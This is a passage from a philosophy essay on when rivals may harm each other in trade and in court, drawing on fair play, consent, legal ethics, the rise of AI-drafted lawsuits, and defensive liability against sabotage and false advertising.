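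Applbaum thinks the argument works only under certain conditions. Tosi lists five for the ordinary principle, and if A's permission depends on a duty that B's owner has, they should apply here too:

1. The scheme has rules that people recognise as binding.
2. It is reasonably just, and distributes its benefits and burdens fairly.
3. The person has voluntarily accepted what it offers.
4. What it offers is a real benefit to her, and worth the cost of following the rules.
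5. Cooperation costs the participants something.

Trade between the two shops has recognised rules, such as those against fraud and price-fixing, and both owners give something up by following them. The trade may also be fair enough. Tosi says that a basketball game can be fair even if one school is from a much richer district, but not if one team has to shoot at a smaller rim. So the trade could be fair enough even if A's owner had more savings than B's, but not if a local by-law allowed only A to advertise.

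The conditions about benefit and acceptance are harder to meet. If the scheme is just the contest between A and B, the shops may well be worse off because of it, since most of the benefits go to outsiders, as Heath stresses. B's owner could be an exception. If she had earned $30,000 a year from A's former customers, three years of trade would more than cover the $70,000 she later lost. But a shop that opened last week has gained almost nothing from the contest, and A may still undercut it.

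A defender of fair play can avoid this problem by treating the whole market economy as the scheme. B's owner surely benefits from that as a consumer. But it is much less clear that she has accepted the benefits voluntarily, because she has to buy food and clothes somewhere. Tosi answers that acceptance is an attitude, so someone can accept a benefit she couldn't have avoided, as long as she wants it, knows the rules and finds it worth the burdens that come with it.

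This helps with most shopkeepers, but it makes A's permission depend on what B's owner thinks. If she firmly opposes capitalism and would gladly pay higher prices in a town where every trade was protected from competition, she has not accepted the benefits in Tosi's sense. A may still cut its prices.

Fair play therefore seems better at showing that a complaint would be hypocritical than at explaining why A may compete. It does give B's owner a reason to follow the rules. If she has relied on A not to spread lies about her goods, she owes A the same restraint.

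Suttle doubts that fair play explains even our ideas of fairness between rivals, because people also use those ideas to criticise the rules. Governments gradually banned many anticompetitive practices, partly because people already thought them unfair. Those people can't have meant only that the practices broke existing rules. Someone who defends A by appealing to fair play likewise needs another reason to think the rules should permit price cuts.

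### Contests that people cannot leave

Both arguments are weaker when people have little choice about taking part. A poker player who dislikes the stakes can go home. B's owner could have avoided competing with A by never opening a shop, but she would then have had to compete for a job.

Hussain (2020), in *Pitting People Against Each Other*, calls an institution "substantially engulfing" if it controls access to important goods that all its members have reason to want, and if we expect them not to be free to leave or dissolve the group whenever they like. A country's property and employment laws fit this description, unlike a casual game of tennis. Hussain thinks a degree of rivalry that is harmless in a game can be a moral defect in a substantially engulfing institution.

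His main example is a physics department with two junior professors, each of whom has a 50 percent chance of getting tenure. At first, each will get it if she makes a significant contribution to her field, whatever happens to the other. Then the department merges the two posts, so only the one who makes the more important contribution can stay. Each still has a 50 percent chance, but now every good paper one publishes pushes the other closer to losing her career, and each has a powerful reason to ignore what she is doing to her colleague.

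Hussain argues that the new scheme treats the colleagues badly even if it is fair and they remain good friends. Colleagues should be able to care about each other's careers, and the scheme gives them strong reasons not to. He calls this estrangement, and thinks something similar happens among citizens who have to beat each other to jobs to get health insurance.

Hussain attributes this to how a scarce good is allocated, not to the scarcity itself. If two patients need the only available kidney, a hospital could give it to the winner of a tennis match or hold a lottery. Either way, one patient will go without, but only the tennis match makes them compete for it.

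Drissen and Engelen, in *Putting yourself on the line*, agree with Hussain but think estrangement is only one of three harms that competitions for jobs, research grants and university places predictably cause. The others are psychological and emotional harm, such as stress and shame, and opportunity costs, meaning the time and effort people could have spent on something else.

They isolate these harms by comparing competitions with other ways of distributing the same goods. Losing a lottery may leave someone just as badly off as losing a contest, but it gives her no reason to think she wasn't good enough. Someone who fails a driving test does learn that she didn't drive well enough, but she knows what she has to do to pass next time and can stop practising once she passes. If the authorities gave licences only to the best drivers, nobody could be sure of having done enough.

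Drissen and Engelen illustrate the opportunity costs of competition with an estimate that the 3,727 people who applied to Australia's main medical research funder in 2012 spent 550 working years on their proposals. Only 20.5 percent succeeded, so the rest lost more than 400 years of work. The psychological evidence is more mixed, and they acknowledge studies that associate competition with higher self-esteem and confidence. They also describe long working hours in competitive jobs as "quasi-voluntary self-exploitation", since nobody forces people to work them but anyone who refuses may fall behind.

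This account does not apply directly to A's price cut, because Drissen and Engelen set aside market competition that works through prices. But B's owner will probably need a job now, and looking for one will put her in the kind of contest they describe.

Choices made under pressure can still count as consent. A patient who will die without an operation has no acceptable alternative, yet her consent still permits the surgeon to operate. The surgeon did not create her need and is offering to meet it. A's owner did not create B's owner's need to earn a living either, but was not offering to meet it. So the fact that B's owner had to compete with someone is poor evidence that she agreed to lose.

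### Blaming the institution

A's owner can reply that these are objections to the system and not to the people who compete in it. Hussain would largely accept this, since he says his theory assesses a society's background institutions and does not tell people how to choose within them. He also thinks markets are acceptable if society limits what people can lose and how much of an advantage they can win. For example, a country might guarantee everyone basic health care and cap the quality of the care people can buy. Drissen and Engelen likewise present the harms as reasons against organising such contests, though stronger reasons can outweigh them, and they favour safety nets that reduce the stakes.

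The physics department example supports the reply. When one of the professors publishes a good paper, she damages her colleague's prospects, but hardly anyone would say she has wronged the colleague. If she held back, she would probably lose her own career without making the scheme any better. The department is to blame for setting them against each other.

But the example also counts against explaining the permission to compete by consent or fair play. The department imposed the new scheme without the professors' agreement. If Hussain is right that the scheme mistreats them, it may not be just enough to create duties of fair play, and neither professor has yet gained anything from it. Still, each may go on publishing, so they may compete even without consent or duties of fair play. A simpler explanation is that neither professor ever had a right that the other stop publishing.

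The reply doesn't excuse everything people do in a badly designed contest. A professor who destroyed a colleague's data would wrong that colleague, however unfair the department had been. Hussain also imagines an emperor who throws two men into an arena and lets only one leave. Each man may run for the door, but we would need a further argument to show that he may break the other's legs first.

Some competitors also share the blame for the institution. If A's owner had campaigned to abolish unemployment benefits, it would be odd to tell B's owner to complain only to the government. But her complaint against A's owner would be about the campaign, not the price cut.

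## Opponents in court

B's owner could have chosen not to go into trade, but she can't avoid court if somebody sues her, because a defendant who ignores a lawsuit usually loses by default.

Lawsuits are also harder to justify than price cuts. A's owner wanted customers, and B's loss was a side effect, but a plaintiff who wants $5,000 from B wants B to lose it. Agmon groups court cases with basketball, as contests where each side has to get in the other's way, but a losing basketball team keeps everything it owned before the game. The shops were competing for customers who belonged to neither of them. The parties to a lawsuit, however, are often arguing about something that already belongs to one of them, and if the court gives it to the other, the owner loses something she had a right to. The view that losing violates no right worked fairly well for trade, but it can't explain why that loss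 is acceptable.

In many cases one side is also wrong. If B doesn't owe the money A claims, A seems to pose an unjust threat to her.

### The mistaken plaintiff

Suppose A sold B a second-hand freezer for $5,000. B's owner paid A's manager in cash, and the manager kept the money and left town. A's owner later finds the invoice, sees no record of payment, and sues. He sincerely and reasonably believes that B still owes the money, but B owes him nothing.

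On McMahan's account, A's owner seems liable to some defensive harm. He is threatening to take money that B's owner has a right to keep, he chose to do so, and he could foresee that he might have the facts wrong. He resembles the frightened resident who mistakes an innocent twin for a murderer, but is if anything more responsible, because he had weeks to make enquiries while the resident had only seconds to think.

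People can threaten each other through officials, and A's owner is asking a court to make B's owner pay. This matters even though he takes nothing himself and she probably has no right against his asking a court to decide. An awkward result is that if the judge believes the invoice and rules for A, she too bears some blameless responsibility for an unjust loss. An account that might make honest judges liable to defensive harm should strictly limit that harm.

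Proportionality provides one limit. B's owner stands to lose only $5,000 and whatever she spends on her defence, so A's owner is certainly not liable to a beating. He is liable to lose the case, and he may also be liable for her costs. If she pays a lawyer $2,000, one of them has to bear that expense, and only he caused the dispute. English courts usually order the loser to pay much of the winner's costs, though generally not in small claims. American courts usually leave each side to pay its own lawyer, so B's owner could win and still be $2,000 worse off.

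Necessity rules out deceit, though proportionality doesn't. B's owner has lost her receipt and could forge another. The forgery would only stop A from collecting money that B doesn't owe, so the harm would hardly be excessive. But it isn't necessary, because she can testify in court, show that she withdrew the cash, and ask the court to summon the manager. Like the victim with the parachute, she has a harmless alternative. Threatening A's owner or breaking into his office to destroy the invoice is unnecessary for the same reason. McMahan would therefore say that A's owner isn't liable to any of these things. Frowe, who doesn't make necessity a condition of liability, would need some other objection to the forgery, such as the wrong it does to the judge.

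The argument is harder to accept if the manager has vanished and the bank has no record of the withdrawal. An honest defence will then probably fail, and the forged receipt may be the only way to save B's money. But A's owner is just as sure that he is in the right. If being right permitted forgery, everyone who felt sure of being right would forge, and judges couldn't rely on the evidence. A court can therefore be an adequate alternative to self-help even if it sometimes reaches the wrong answer, and a defence of courts has to allow for such errors.

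### Treating both sides alike

Until the judge rules, A and B have the same procedural rights. Each may hire a lawyer, call witnesses and challenge the other's evidence. Neither lawyer acts unprofessionally by representing the side that turns out to be wrong. This resembles Walzer's view that soldiers on both sides of a war may fight if they obey the rules.

*Lawyering for Justice in a Flawed Democracy* (Ellmann 1990) reviews a book by the American philosopher David Luban, who reduces the usual view of lawyers to two principles. The first, partisanship, is that a lawyer must do whatever the rules allow to achieve the client's objectives. The second, nonaccountability, is that the lawyer is not morally answerable for those objectives or for the means used to achieve them.

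The most familiar defence of this arrangement is that it finds the truth. A's lawyer will produce the invoice, B's lawyer will ask what became of the manager, and the judge will learn more than she would from two lawyers who each tried to be impartial. Another defence is that it protects rights. B's owner may not know what the law entitles her to, and if her lawyer decided in advance that she was probably lying, nobody would present her case.

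Wendel (2021), in *Pluralism, Polarization, and the Common Good*, offers a different defence, arguing that people who will never agree about justice can still agree on fair procedures for settling conflicts. He thinks lawyers should be loyal to the law and its procedures rather than to their own idea of the public interest. One of his examples is the 2020 American presidential election, when even Republican-leaning law firms declined to help Donald Trump contest the result. Lawyers with a duty to the law could refuse without arguing with Trump's supporters about what the common good was, as they would have had to do if their duty were to the common good.

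Wendel's defence suits the freezer case best. The two owners may never agree about whether the cash changed hands, but both can accept a judge's ruling, which can end their quarrel even if it is mistaken. The defence has limits, though, because both sides need a proper hearing to settle a dispute peacefully, but it is less obvious that either needs a lawyer who will hide the truth.

### How much the system excuses

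Luban argues that lawyers use the adversary system to excuse far more than it can. As Ellmann explains, Luban thinks a professional role can justify breaking ordinary morality only if the institution is justified, the institution needs the role, the role requires a certain kind of behaviour, and the act is of that kind. Luban finds the first step, that the institution is justified, the weakest.

Spaulding (2008), in *The Rule of Law in Action*, sets out Luban's objections to the adversary system before defending it against them. Luban argues that partisan lawyers often obscure the truth and press for more than their clients are entitled to, at the expense of their opponents' rights. He also argues that Americans have merely grown used to the system without consenting to it. He thinks the only remaining reasons to keep it are that nobody has a clearly better alternative and that replacing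 it would be a huge task. These reasons are good enough to justify keeping the system, but they give it "only slight moral force", so it can excuse only slight wrongs.

Spaulding describes a case that tests this. Samuel Williston, a famous scholar of contract law, once represented the defendant in a financial dispute. The judge ruled for his client, citing as one reason a supposed fact that Williston knew to be false. Williston had the letter that disproved it in front of him, but he kept quiet. He felt uncomfortable but never doubted that his silence was proper. The plaintiff's lawyers had not asked for the letter, so a defender of the system could blame them. But Williston let the judge decide the case partly on a mistake he could have corrected in a sentence, and that seems more than a slight wrong against the plaintiff.

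Luban makes an exception for the weak, generally approving of all-out advocacy for a criminal defendant facing the state, or for someone who bought a refrigerator on credit and is fighting a large finance company. The worry about unequal contests is sensible, but relative strength is an odd basis for deciding what an opponent is owed. If A is the bigger shop, B's lawyer might have more freedom to mislead the court than A's lawyer, although the size of the shops has no bearing on who paid for the freezer. Ellmann finds the principle ambiguous and in some respects unfair. He also thinks Luban exaggerates how partisan lawyers have to be, since they can turn clients away, urge them to behave better and often withdraw.

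Spaulding mainly objects that Luban never says how serious a wrong must be before it overrides a professional duty, or who should judge. Lawyers seldom know all the facts, and if they regularly betrayed clients for moral reasons, clients would stop confiding in them.

### Lawyers who look at the merits

William Simon, another American legal scholar, argues that lawyers should do whatever seems likely to promote justice in the particular case. By justice he mainly means the legal merits, interpreted broadly to include the principles behind the rules. His position is the closest in legal ethics to McMahan's view of war, because it makes what a lawyer may do depend partly on whether the client is in the right.

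In *Authoritarian Legal Ethics*, a review of an earlier book by Wendel, Simon imagines a lawyer defending a man accused of robbery. A witness will testify that the man was at the scene. The lawyer knows this is true, because the client has admitted it, but also knows that the witness has a perjury conviction. No rule forbids the lawyer from using the conviction to make the witness look like a liar. Simon thinks this doesn't settle whether the lawyer should do so, because the law also contains a principle that parties should not mislead the court. Someone might answer that even a guilty defendant may make the prosecution prove its case, but that also appeals to a principle, so the lawyer has to decide which principle matters more.

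Simon describes a case in which presenting perjured testimony might be the choice most faithful to the law. In the 1970s, a prosecutor revives a forgotten statute against sex outside marriage and uses it only against poor, pregnant women of colour. One of them has no realistic defence in the local court, but would almost certainly go free if she and the child's father lied about where they had slept together. The necessity argument against deceit fails here because the court offers her no protection. The case doesn't help B's owner, who faces an honest opponent in a court that will listen to both of them.

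Wendel worries that lawyers disagree about justice as much as everyone else. Simon accepts that institutions deserve respect, but denies that this always means obeying their rules without weighing anything else. He mentions Daniel Bibb, a Manhattan prosecutor who spent two years investigating a case and thought the defendants were innocent. When his superiors told him to go ahead, Bibb gave up some of his advantages by sharing information with the defence and not attacking witnesses he believed. Wendel thought this disrespected the legal system. Simon replies that Wendel presumed Bibb's superiors had acted in good faith, which Bibb disputed.

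Simon's view is persuasive when a lawyer knows the truth, as Bibb thought he did, but it is much harder to apply to the freezer dispute. A's lawyer has an invoice, B's lawyer has no receipt, and both clients are sincere. If each lawyer acts on the merits as they appear to him, each will fight the case. Before a trial, lawyers are often no better than soldiers at telling whose cause is just, though a war has no judge to determine it.

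### The cost to the lawyer

Daniel Markovits thinks partisanship compromises lawyers morally even when they obey the rules. In *Integrity and the Incongruities of Justice*, Zipursky (2010) explains that Markovits rejects the claim that vigorous advocacy produces more justice in the long run. A system that let lawyers hold back when they were about to defeat justice might produce more of it. The claim also isn't plausible where the laws are bad or only some people can afford lawyers. Finally, when lawyers knowingly help to violate someone's rights, the good the system does for other people can't make up for it.

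Markovits also argues that lawyers have a professional duty to "lie and cheat" for their clients, and that good overall results aren't enough to preserve the integrity of someone who cares about honesty but does this every day. He proposes that lawyers see themselves as serving a different virtue, fidelity to the client. By speaking faithfully for people who would otherwise feel unheard, they help those people accept the court's decision as legitimate.

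Zipursky thinks "lie" is too strong, though he agrees that lawyers often have to be much less than candid. A's lawyer believes that B never paid, so he isn't lying when he argues it. Williston's silence is harder to justify. Fidelity may help a lawyer in his position live with his silence, but the person on the other side could fairly ask why that should matter to her.

### Rules for honourable fighting

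The Canadian legal scholar Allan Hutchinson has applied just war ideas to lawyers. Slaw's *Book Review* of his *Fighting Fair* (2015) quotes him as saying that lawyers should stop acting as hired guns and become "honorable warriors". Military ethics requires soldiers to justify all the violence they use and forbids unjust methods even in a just war. Hutchinson infers that lawyers should directly consider people who aren't their clients and pursue their clients' aims proportionately.

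One of his cases comes from Minnesota. A man injured in a car accident sued the driver. The driver's lawyer obtained a medical report showing that the plaintiff had an aneurysm that could kill him at any moment. The plaintiff's own doctor had missed the aneurysm, and nobody on the plaintiff's side asked for the report. Disclosing the aneurysm might save the plaintiff's life but would greatly increase the damages the driver had to pay. On the traditional view of confidentiality, the lawyer could not tell the plaintiff without the driver's permission.

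Proportionality is useful here because no amount of money saved for the driver could be worth the plaintiff's life. The plaintiff also had a good claim, so he was not liable to any harm. But the lawyer should have told him even if his claim had been bad. Hutchinson's approach gets this right regardless of who deserved to win, which makes it closer to the traditional rules for soldiers than to McMahan's revision of them. It gives less guidance about ordinary tactics, which harm the other side by roughly the amount in dispute.

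### Where the law draws the line

Legal systems let people bring claims that fail, but they limit which claims people may bring and for what purposes. In American federal courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, that the filing has some basis in fact and law, and that its purpose isn't to harass the other side or run up costs. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most states base their rules, also forbid lawyers to bring frivolous claims.

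Victims of groundless lawsuits can sometimes sue their opponents for malicious prosecution. This claim began as a remedy for groundless criminal charges, but England and many American states now extend it to civil suits. The victim generally has to show that the original case ended in her favour, that her opponent had no reasonable grounds for it, and that he brought it for an improper purpose.

Abuse of process is the use of a legal procedure to get something it isn't meant to provide. In the English case of *Grainger v Hill* (1838), a ship's captain won damages from two lenders who had him arrested over a debt that wasn't yet due. They wanted to make him hand over the ship's register, without which he couldn't sail.

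Model Rule 4.4 bars lawyers from using tactics that have "no substantial purpose other than to embarrass, delay, or burden a third person", and courts have applied it to opponents as well as bystanders. A lawyer may demand B's bank records to find out whether she withdrew the cash, even if she finds this burdensome, but may not demand twenty years of records just to burden her.

A's owner breaks none of these rules. His claim has a basis, and he wants only the money he thinks B owes. The law therefore makes him pay legal costs at most, which is more lenient than the responsibility account.

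Consent explains these rules worst of the three answers to what permits harm to rivals. B's owner agreed to nothing and may never have been in court before. Fair play explains them somewhat better, because she relies on the courts to make her own customers pay and so can hardly refuse to answer when someone else uses them. But fair play doesn't explain which tactics she has to put up with.

The view that no right is violated can partly explain this case, because B's owner plausibly has no right against an honest request for a ruling. Ripstein could add that a lawsuit, unlike a price cut, makes a claim on her property and so needs a court's authority. That would still leave open what courts should authorise.

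The most direct answer to that question is that the good a contest does permits the harm it causes. Courts exist to settle real disputes peacefully and, as far as possible, correctly. Baseless claims, suits brought to extort something else, and demands designed only to exhaust the other side do not serve that purpose. Honest claims serve it even when they fail, because nobody can know in advance which claims will fail, and people with good claims would be afraid to sue if every loser had to pay damages.

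But the licence covers less in court than in trade. Suppose the judge rules for A, B pays, and a year later the manager confesses. A's owner ought to give the $5,000 back, even if the law no longer makes him. Yet if he later learns that his price cut ruined B, he doesn't have to return the profits. The licence allowed him to ask the court for the money and accept it in good faith, but B's owner had a right to it all along.

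### Claims drafted by AI

All these rules developed when bringing a claim took considerable time or money. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, observes that people never pursue most of their legal claims because they lack access to justice, and that AI sharply reduces the cost of producing legal documents.

Garfield.Law, a British firm, shows what people could gain. In a news release, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees solicitors in England and Wales, calls it the first purely AI-based firm it has authorised. According to the London law firm Slaughter and May, Garfield was authorised in May 2025, recovers unpaid debts of up to £10,000, and has said that its clients have started more than 600 claims. The Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026) reports that a freelancer used it to write to a hospitality business that hadn't paid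 her, then to prepare and issue a court claim. She won £7,000 in June 2026. In Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, Garfield's founder said other law firms had quickly seen how they could use it to run more small claims without hiring staff.

In the United States, most of the evidence concerns people who sue without a lawyer. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases not brought by prisoners. At least one party represented itself in roughly 11 percent of cases for about two decades, and in 16.8 percent in the 2025 financial year. They also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, many of them written by lawyers. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. In state courts, KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay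 Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a Stanford finding that over a third of this year's civil suits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, a technology director at the National Center for State Courts says that rising consumer debt could also be responsible, and that self-represented filings grew by nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013, a period that included the Great Recession. But the recent rise is much steeper. Shah and Levy count 41,490 self-represented cases in 2025, up from a yearly average of 23,210 before 2023. Debt would probably produce more defendants, yet nearly all the growth comes from plaintiffs, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly.

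The new claims don't seem to succeed more often. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that among civil rights cases and suits under various other federal statutes, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of those with AI-like complaints, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest. The AI-like complaints cited more law and came disproportionately from first-time plaintiffs, so they are not just the work of a few habitual litigants. Shah and Levy find that outcomes have hardly changed overall, and that self-represented parties clearly win less than 1 percent of the cases that end within six months.

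Opponents have to respond to a claim even if it has no merit. In Shah and Levy's data, the number of entries on the court's record in the first 180 days of a self-represented case rose from 16.9 to 23.3. In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), one American defence lawyer said that such employment cases cost about 10 to 15 percent more to defend than usual. Another said she had received replies to her filings within an hour. Defendants also pay lawyers to check whether the cases cited in a complaint exist.

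In the freezer case, this changes both owners' incentives. Suppose A's owner has only a 30 percent chance of winning $5,000, so his claim is worth $1,500 on average. If a lawyer charges $2,000, he is better off not suing. If an AI tool does the work for $100, he gains $1,400 on average by suing. B's owner still needs her $2,000 lawyer, and with a 30 percent chance of losing $5,000, her expected loss is $3,500. She would save money by paying him $3,000 to drop the claim, although she owes him nothing. The American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns companies against routinely paying off weak claims because it encourages more of them.

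AI drafting also helps people with good claims. Someone with a 90 percent chance of recovering $2,000 couldn't sensibly pay that lawyer either, so the debtor could keep the money. A general ban on AI-drafted claims would therefore protect people who owe money as well as people who don't.

Courts have begun to respond to the worst cases. Baker Donelson, another American firm, describes a Delaware case in which a plaintiff made more than 49 filings and used AI without checking its work properly. The judge excused the defendant from answering further filings unless the court ordered a response. Strom reports an award of more than $66,000 against a man who kept citing invented cases, even after apologising for it. The award was the largest of its kind in one database, but his opponents had asked for more than $210,000, so they were left with most of the legal costs they had claimed.

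Jacqueline So's *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (2026) reports that Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, says lawyers' fees once kept legal arguments short, and that judges should now use their existing power to penalise unreasonable conduct through costs orders. He would be more lenient with someone who honestly believes an AI tool's output than with someone who keeps relying on a case after learning that it doesn't exist.

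## When a rival does become liable

A's owner was honestly mistaken about the freezer but was still liable to lose his case. We would expect a rival who cheats on purpose to be liable to more harm. But some kinds of cheating don't threaten anything the other business clearly has a right to.

### Sabotage, stolen secrets and predatory prices

Sabotage is the simplest case. If B's owner sets out to wreck A's delivery van, she threatens A's property and has no excuse, so under every account of liability, A's owner may stop her. He may lock the gate or grab her arm, and may use more force if nothing gentler will work.

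Once a rival has wrecked the van, A's owner can no longer defend it but can still make her pay. In *Defensive and Remedial Liability*, Steel argues that a wrongdoer is liable to such remedies for the same reasons, or very similar ones, that she was liable to defensive force. If a thief reaches for your bag, you may grab his arm. If he gets the bag and runs, you may trip him for the same reason, because the bag is still yours. Some compensation also prevents harm, for example by paying for treatment that keeps an injured leg from becoming arthritic. If Steel is right, defensive liability in business usually takes the form of court orders and damages.

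Suppose instead that B's owner bribes A's bookkeeper for a list of what A pays its suppliers. Bellaby (2023), in *The Ethics of Economic Espionage*, notes that philosophers base rights over information on either privacy or ownership of what one has produced. On either basis, A's right to its list is weaker than its right to the van. A would have had no complaint if B's owner had worked out the same prices by telephoning suppliers. The bribe still makes the threat unjust, and B's owner is liable to give the list back, to stop using it, and to hand over whatever she earned only because of it.

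Predatory pricing is harder to classify. If B's owner sells below cost to drive A out and then raise her prices, she uses only her own goods and deceives nobody. The benefits of competition may not license what she does, but it is hard to say whose rights she threatens. Future customers will pay more, but they have no right to low prices. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the US Supreme Court repeated its view that antitrust law protects "competition, not competitors". It required a firm suing over predatory pricing to show that the prices were below cost and that the predator could expect to recover its losses later. A's owner can match B's prices whether or not B's owner is liable to anything. Her liability matters only if he wants to do something that would normally infringe her rights, such as having a court take her money.

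### The false advertiser

Fraud on customers raises the same difficulty. Suppose B's owner advertises polyester blankets as pure wool, which will cost A $30,000 in profit over six months. B's customers have a right not to be deceived, so the owner poses an unjust threat to them. But the blankets are warm and fairly cheap, and the customers overpay by a total of only $3,000. How much harm the owner is liable to suffer may depend on whether A's much larger loss also counts.

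Cornell thinks that false advertising wrongs a rival who loses sales, even though it violates none of the rival's rights. But the usual accounts of liability require a threat to someone's rights. If both are correct, A's $30,000 loss doesn't help make B's owner liable. A's owner may help protect the customers from being deceived and overcharged, but he may not harm B's owner to defend his own sales.

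Tax fraud makes the problem clearer, because customers may gain from it. Cornell mentions a 2006 case in which the US Supreme Court refused to let a business use an anti-racketeering law to sue a competitor over alleged tax fraud. A firm that evades tax and passes on the savings cheats the public and takes sales from honest firms. If honest firms have no right to those sales, then on the usual accounts they may not defend their trade against the fraud.

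*In defense of no one* (Bowen and Goodrich, 2025) rejects the assumption behind this result. It argues that a person can be liable without threatening to wrong anyone, as long as her act is impermissible all things considered.

In Bowen and Goodrich's main example, Alma must choose whether to conserve resources or deplete them. If she depletes them, people will live slightly better for the next century and much worse several centuries from now. But her choice also affects who will be born. The people in the poorer future will have lives worth living, and they would never have existed if she had conserved. So she makes none of them worse off, and Bowen and Goodrich conclude that she wrongs nobody. They still think that depleting is seriously wrong, and that we would not wrong Alma by harming her to some degree to stop her.

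Bowen and Goodrich reject the objection that harming Alma is only the lesser evil, because we would then owe her compensation, which seems absurd. They also imagine a case in which harming an uninvolved woman, Bea, to the same extent would startle Alma and stop her just as well. If neither woman were liable, we would have no reason to harm one rather than the other, but clearly we should harm Alma.

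Readers who doubt that we can act wrongly towards people who would otherwise not exist may prefer another of their cases. A man who used to suffer from migraines agrees to let someone kill him, because his death will spare a stranger ten hours of migraine. His consent means the killer won't wrong him. Yet it seems a third person may use some force, but not lethal force, to prevent the killing.

Bowen and Goodrich explain these verdicts by saying that only something important can remove a person's right against harm. Violating another person's rights is important enough, and so are other serious wrongs.

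On their view, B's owner could not escape liability on the ground that A had no right to its sales. That alone would not make her liable for A's loss, since they offer impermissibility only as a necessary condition. As they describe it, the view they reject requires that somebody be wronged, and they note that some philosophers think a person can be wronged even if no right is infringed. If Cornell is right that A's owner is wronged, B's owner may meet that condition too. Only accounts that require an infringed right, such as Thomson's and Quong's, would then rule out her liability.

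The main objection to dropping the condition is that doing so may make too many people liable. Suppose B's delivery driver parks illegally, reaches a customer first and wins an order that A would have had. He has acted impermissibly, but it would be absurd to let A's owner slash his tyres. Bowen and Goodrich reply that a trivial wrong makes a person liable to trivial harm at most, perhaps to being made to feel a little guilty. They add that liability may have other conditions, such as a minimum seriousness, but they don't settle what these are. It therefore remains unclear when breaking minor rules, as firms often do, makes them liable to more than trivial harm.

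Another drawback is that their view weakens McMahan's comparison between defending people from harm and compensating them afterwards. If Alma depletes the resources, there is nobody she could owe compensation to. This problem doesn't arise in trade, because B's owner can pay A.

Steel's argument makes it hard to deny that B's owner is liable. If defence and compensation have the same basis and she isn't liable for A's loss, then a court would wrong her by making her pay for it. But American law lets rivals recover such losses from dishonest advertisers, and few people think that this wrongs the advertisers. Someone who wants to keep the rights condition could instead say that A's owner does have a right not to suffer harm without adequate justification. B's owner would then be liable on the usual accounts too.

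### Where her liability stops

So suppose that A's whole loss counts. It will build up at $5,000 a month for six months unless A's owner does something. He has five options, with invented figures:

| Option | Loss prevented | Cost to A | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a test showing what the blankets are made of | $15,000 | $1,000 | B loses sales it won by lying |
| Complain to a regulator, which stops the adverts after two months | $20,000 | $500 | B loses sales it won by lying |
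| Sue for any loss that remains | None, but A may recover the money | $10,000 | B pays damages |
| Advertise A's own polyester blankets as cashmere | $30,000 | Very little | A's customers overpay by $3,000 |
| Break into B's systems and shut them down | $30,000 | Very little | B suffers $20,000 of damage to its honest trade, and customers lose orders |

Publishing the test should come first. A's owner would be free to tell the truth even if B's owner were liable to nothing. He can complain to the regulator at the same time. Publishing the test halves A's losses in the first two months, from $10,000 to $5,000, and the regulator then prevents the remaining $20,000 in losses. His costs are $1,500, so A ends up $6,500 worse off.

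B's owner is liable to pay that $6,500, since she caused the loss by lying. If she refuses, suing is the least harmful way to make her pay. But if the suit costs A $10,000 and each side pays its own lawyer, A would lose another $3,500 even if it won. A's owner may then have no worthwhile legal remedy, which makes the break-in tempting.

In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan separates the two tests that the break-in has to pass. Proportionality compares a defensive act with doing nothing, while necessity compares it with other ways of averting the same harm. The break-in may well be narrowly proportionate, since it would save A $30,000 and do $20,000 of damage. The woman who would bear that damage is lying for profit, and a culpable person can be liable to more harm than she threatens.

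The break-in is much less likely to be necessary, because it would leave A only $6,500 better off than the lawful measures do. On one proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, harm to a liable person counts for less than harm to others when we compare means of defence. Even so, the break-in would be better than the lawful measures only if each dollar B's owner lost counted less than a third as much as a dollar A lost. Perhaps a liar's losses should count for that little, but some of B's customers would also lose their orders, and their losses count in full.

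The cashmere adverts are easier to rule out. They would leave A $6,500 better off than the lawful measures would, but they would cost $3,000 to customers who are not liable to any harm. A gain of about twice the harm falls well short of a lesser-evil justification, and the customers could also complain of being deceived. Lying in return could also hurt A in court. Cornell reports that when POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its juice label, a judge let Coca-Cola argue that POM's own advertising had misled customers.

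B's owner is therefore liable to lose the sales she won by lying, to withdraw the adverts, and to pay for the losses they caused. She isn't liable to lose her computer systems or her honest trade. If no regulator or court could reach her, for instance because she sold anonymously from abroad, disabling the false adverts might be necessary, but shutting down the rest of her business still would not be.

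### If A's owner goes too far

If A's owner breaks in anyway, he acts wrongly, but philosophers disagree about whether he wrongs B's owner. McMahan's view implies that he does, because she isn't liable to unnecessary harm. On Frowe's view, she has no complaint of her own if the break-in stops the adverts and is proportionate, even though it is impermissible. That is hard to accept, because she seems entitled to the cost of repairing systems that he had no need to touch.

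Jonathan Quong and Joanna Firth suggest a compromise in which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a culpable attacker keeps a humanitarian right not to be seriously harmed when others can easily avoid harming him. This works well for a gunman whose victim could escape by parachute. But the right comes from people's urgent needs, so it would protect B's owner from a beating better than it would protect her website.

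McMahan's view has its own awkward consequence. Suppose a victim could safely retreat and call the police, but decides to kill her attacker instead. If he isn't liable to be killed, she now threatens him unjustly, and it seems he may fight back, which many people find absurd. Bowen and Goodrich argue that Frowe's side may face the same problem if impermissible conduct can make people liable, because both sides agree that the killing is impermissible.

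The consequence is less troubling in business. B's owner may change her passwords and call the police. If these measures work, breaking into A's systems is unnecessary and therefore impermissible.

### Lying to a liar

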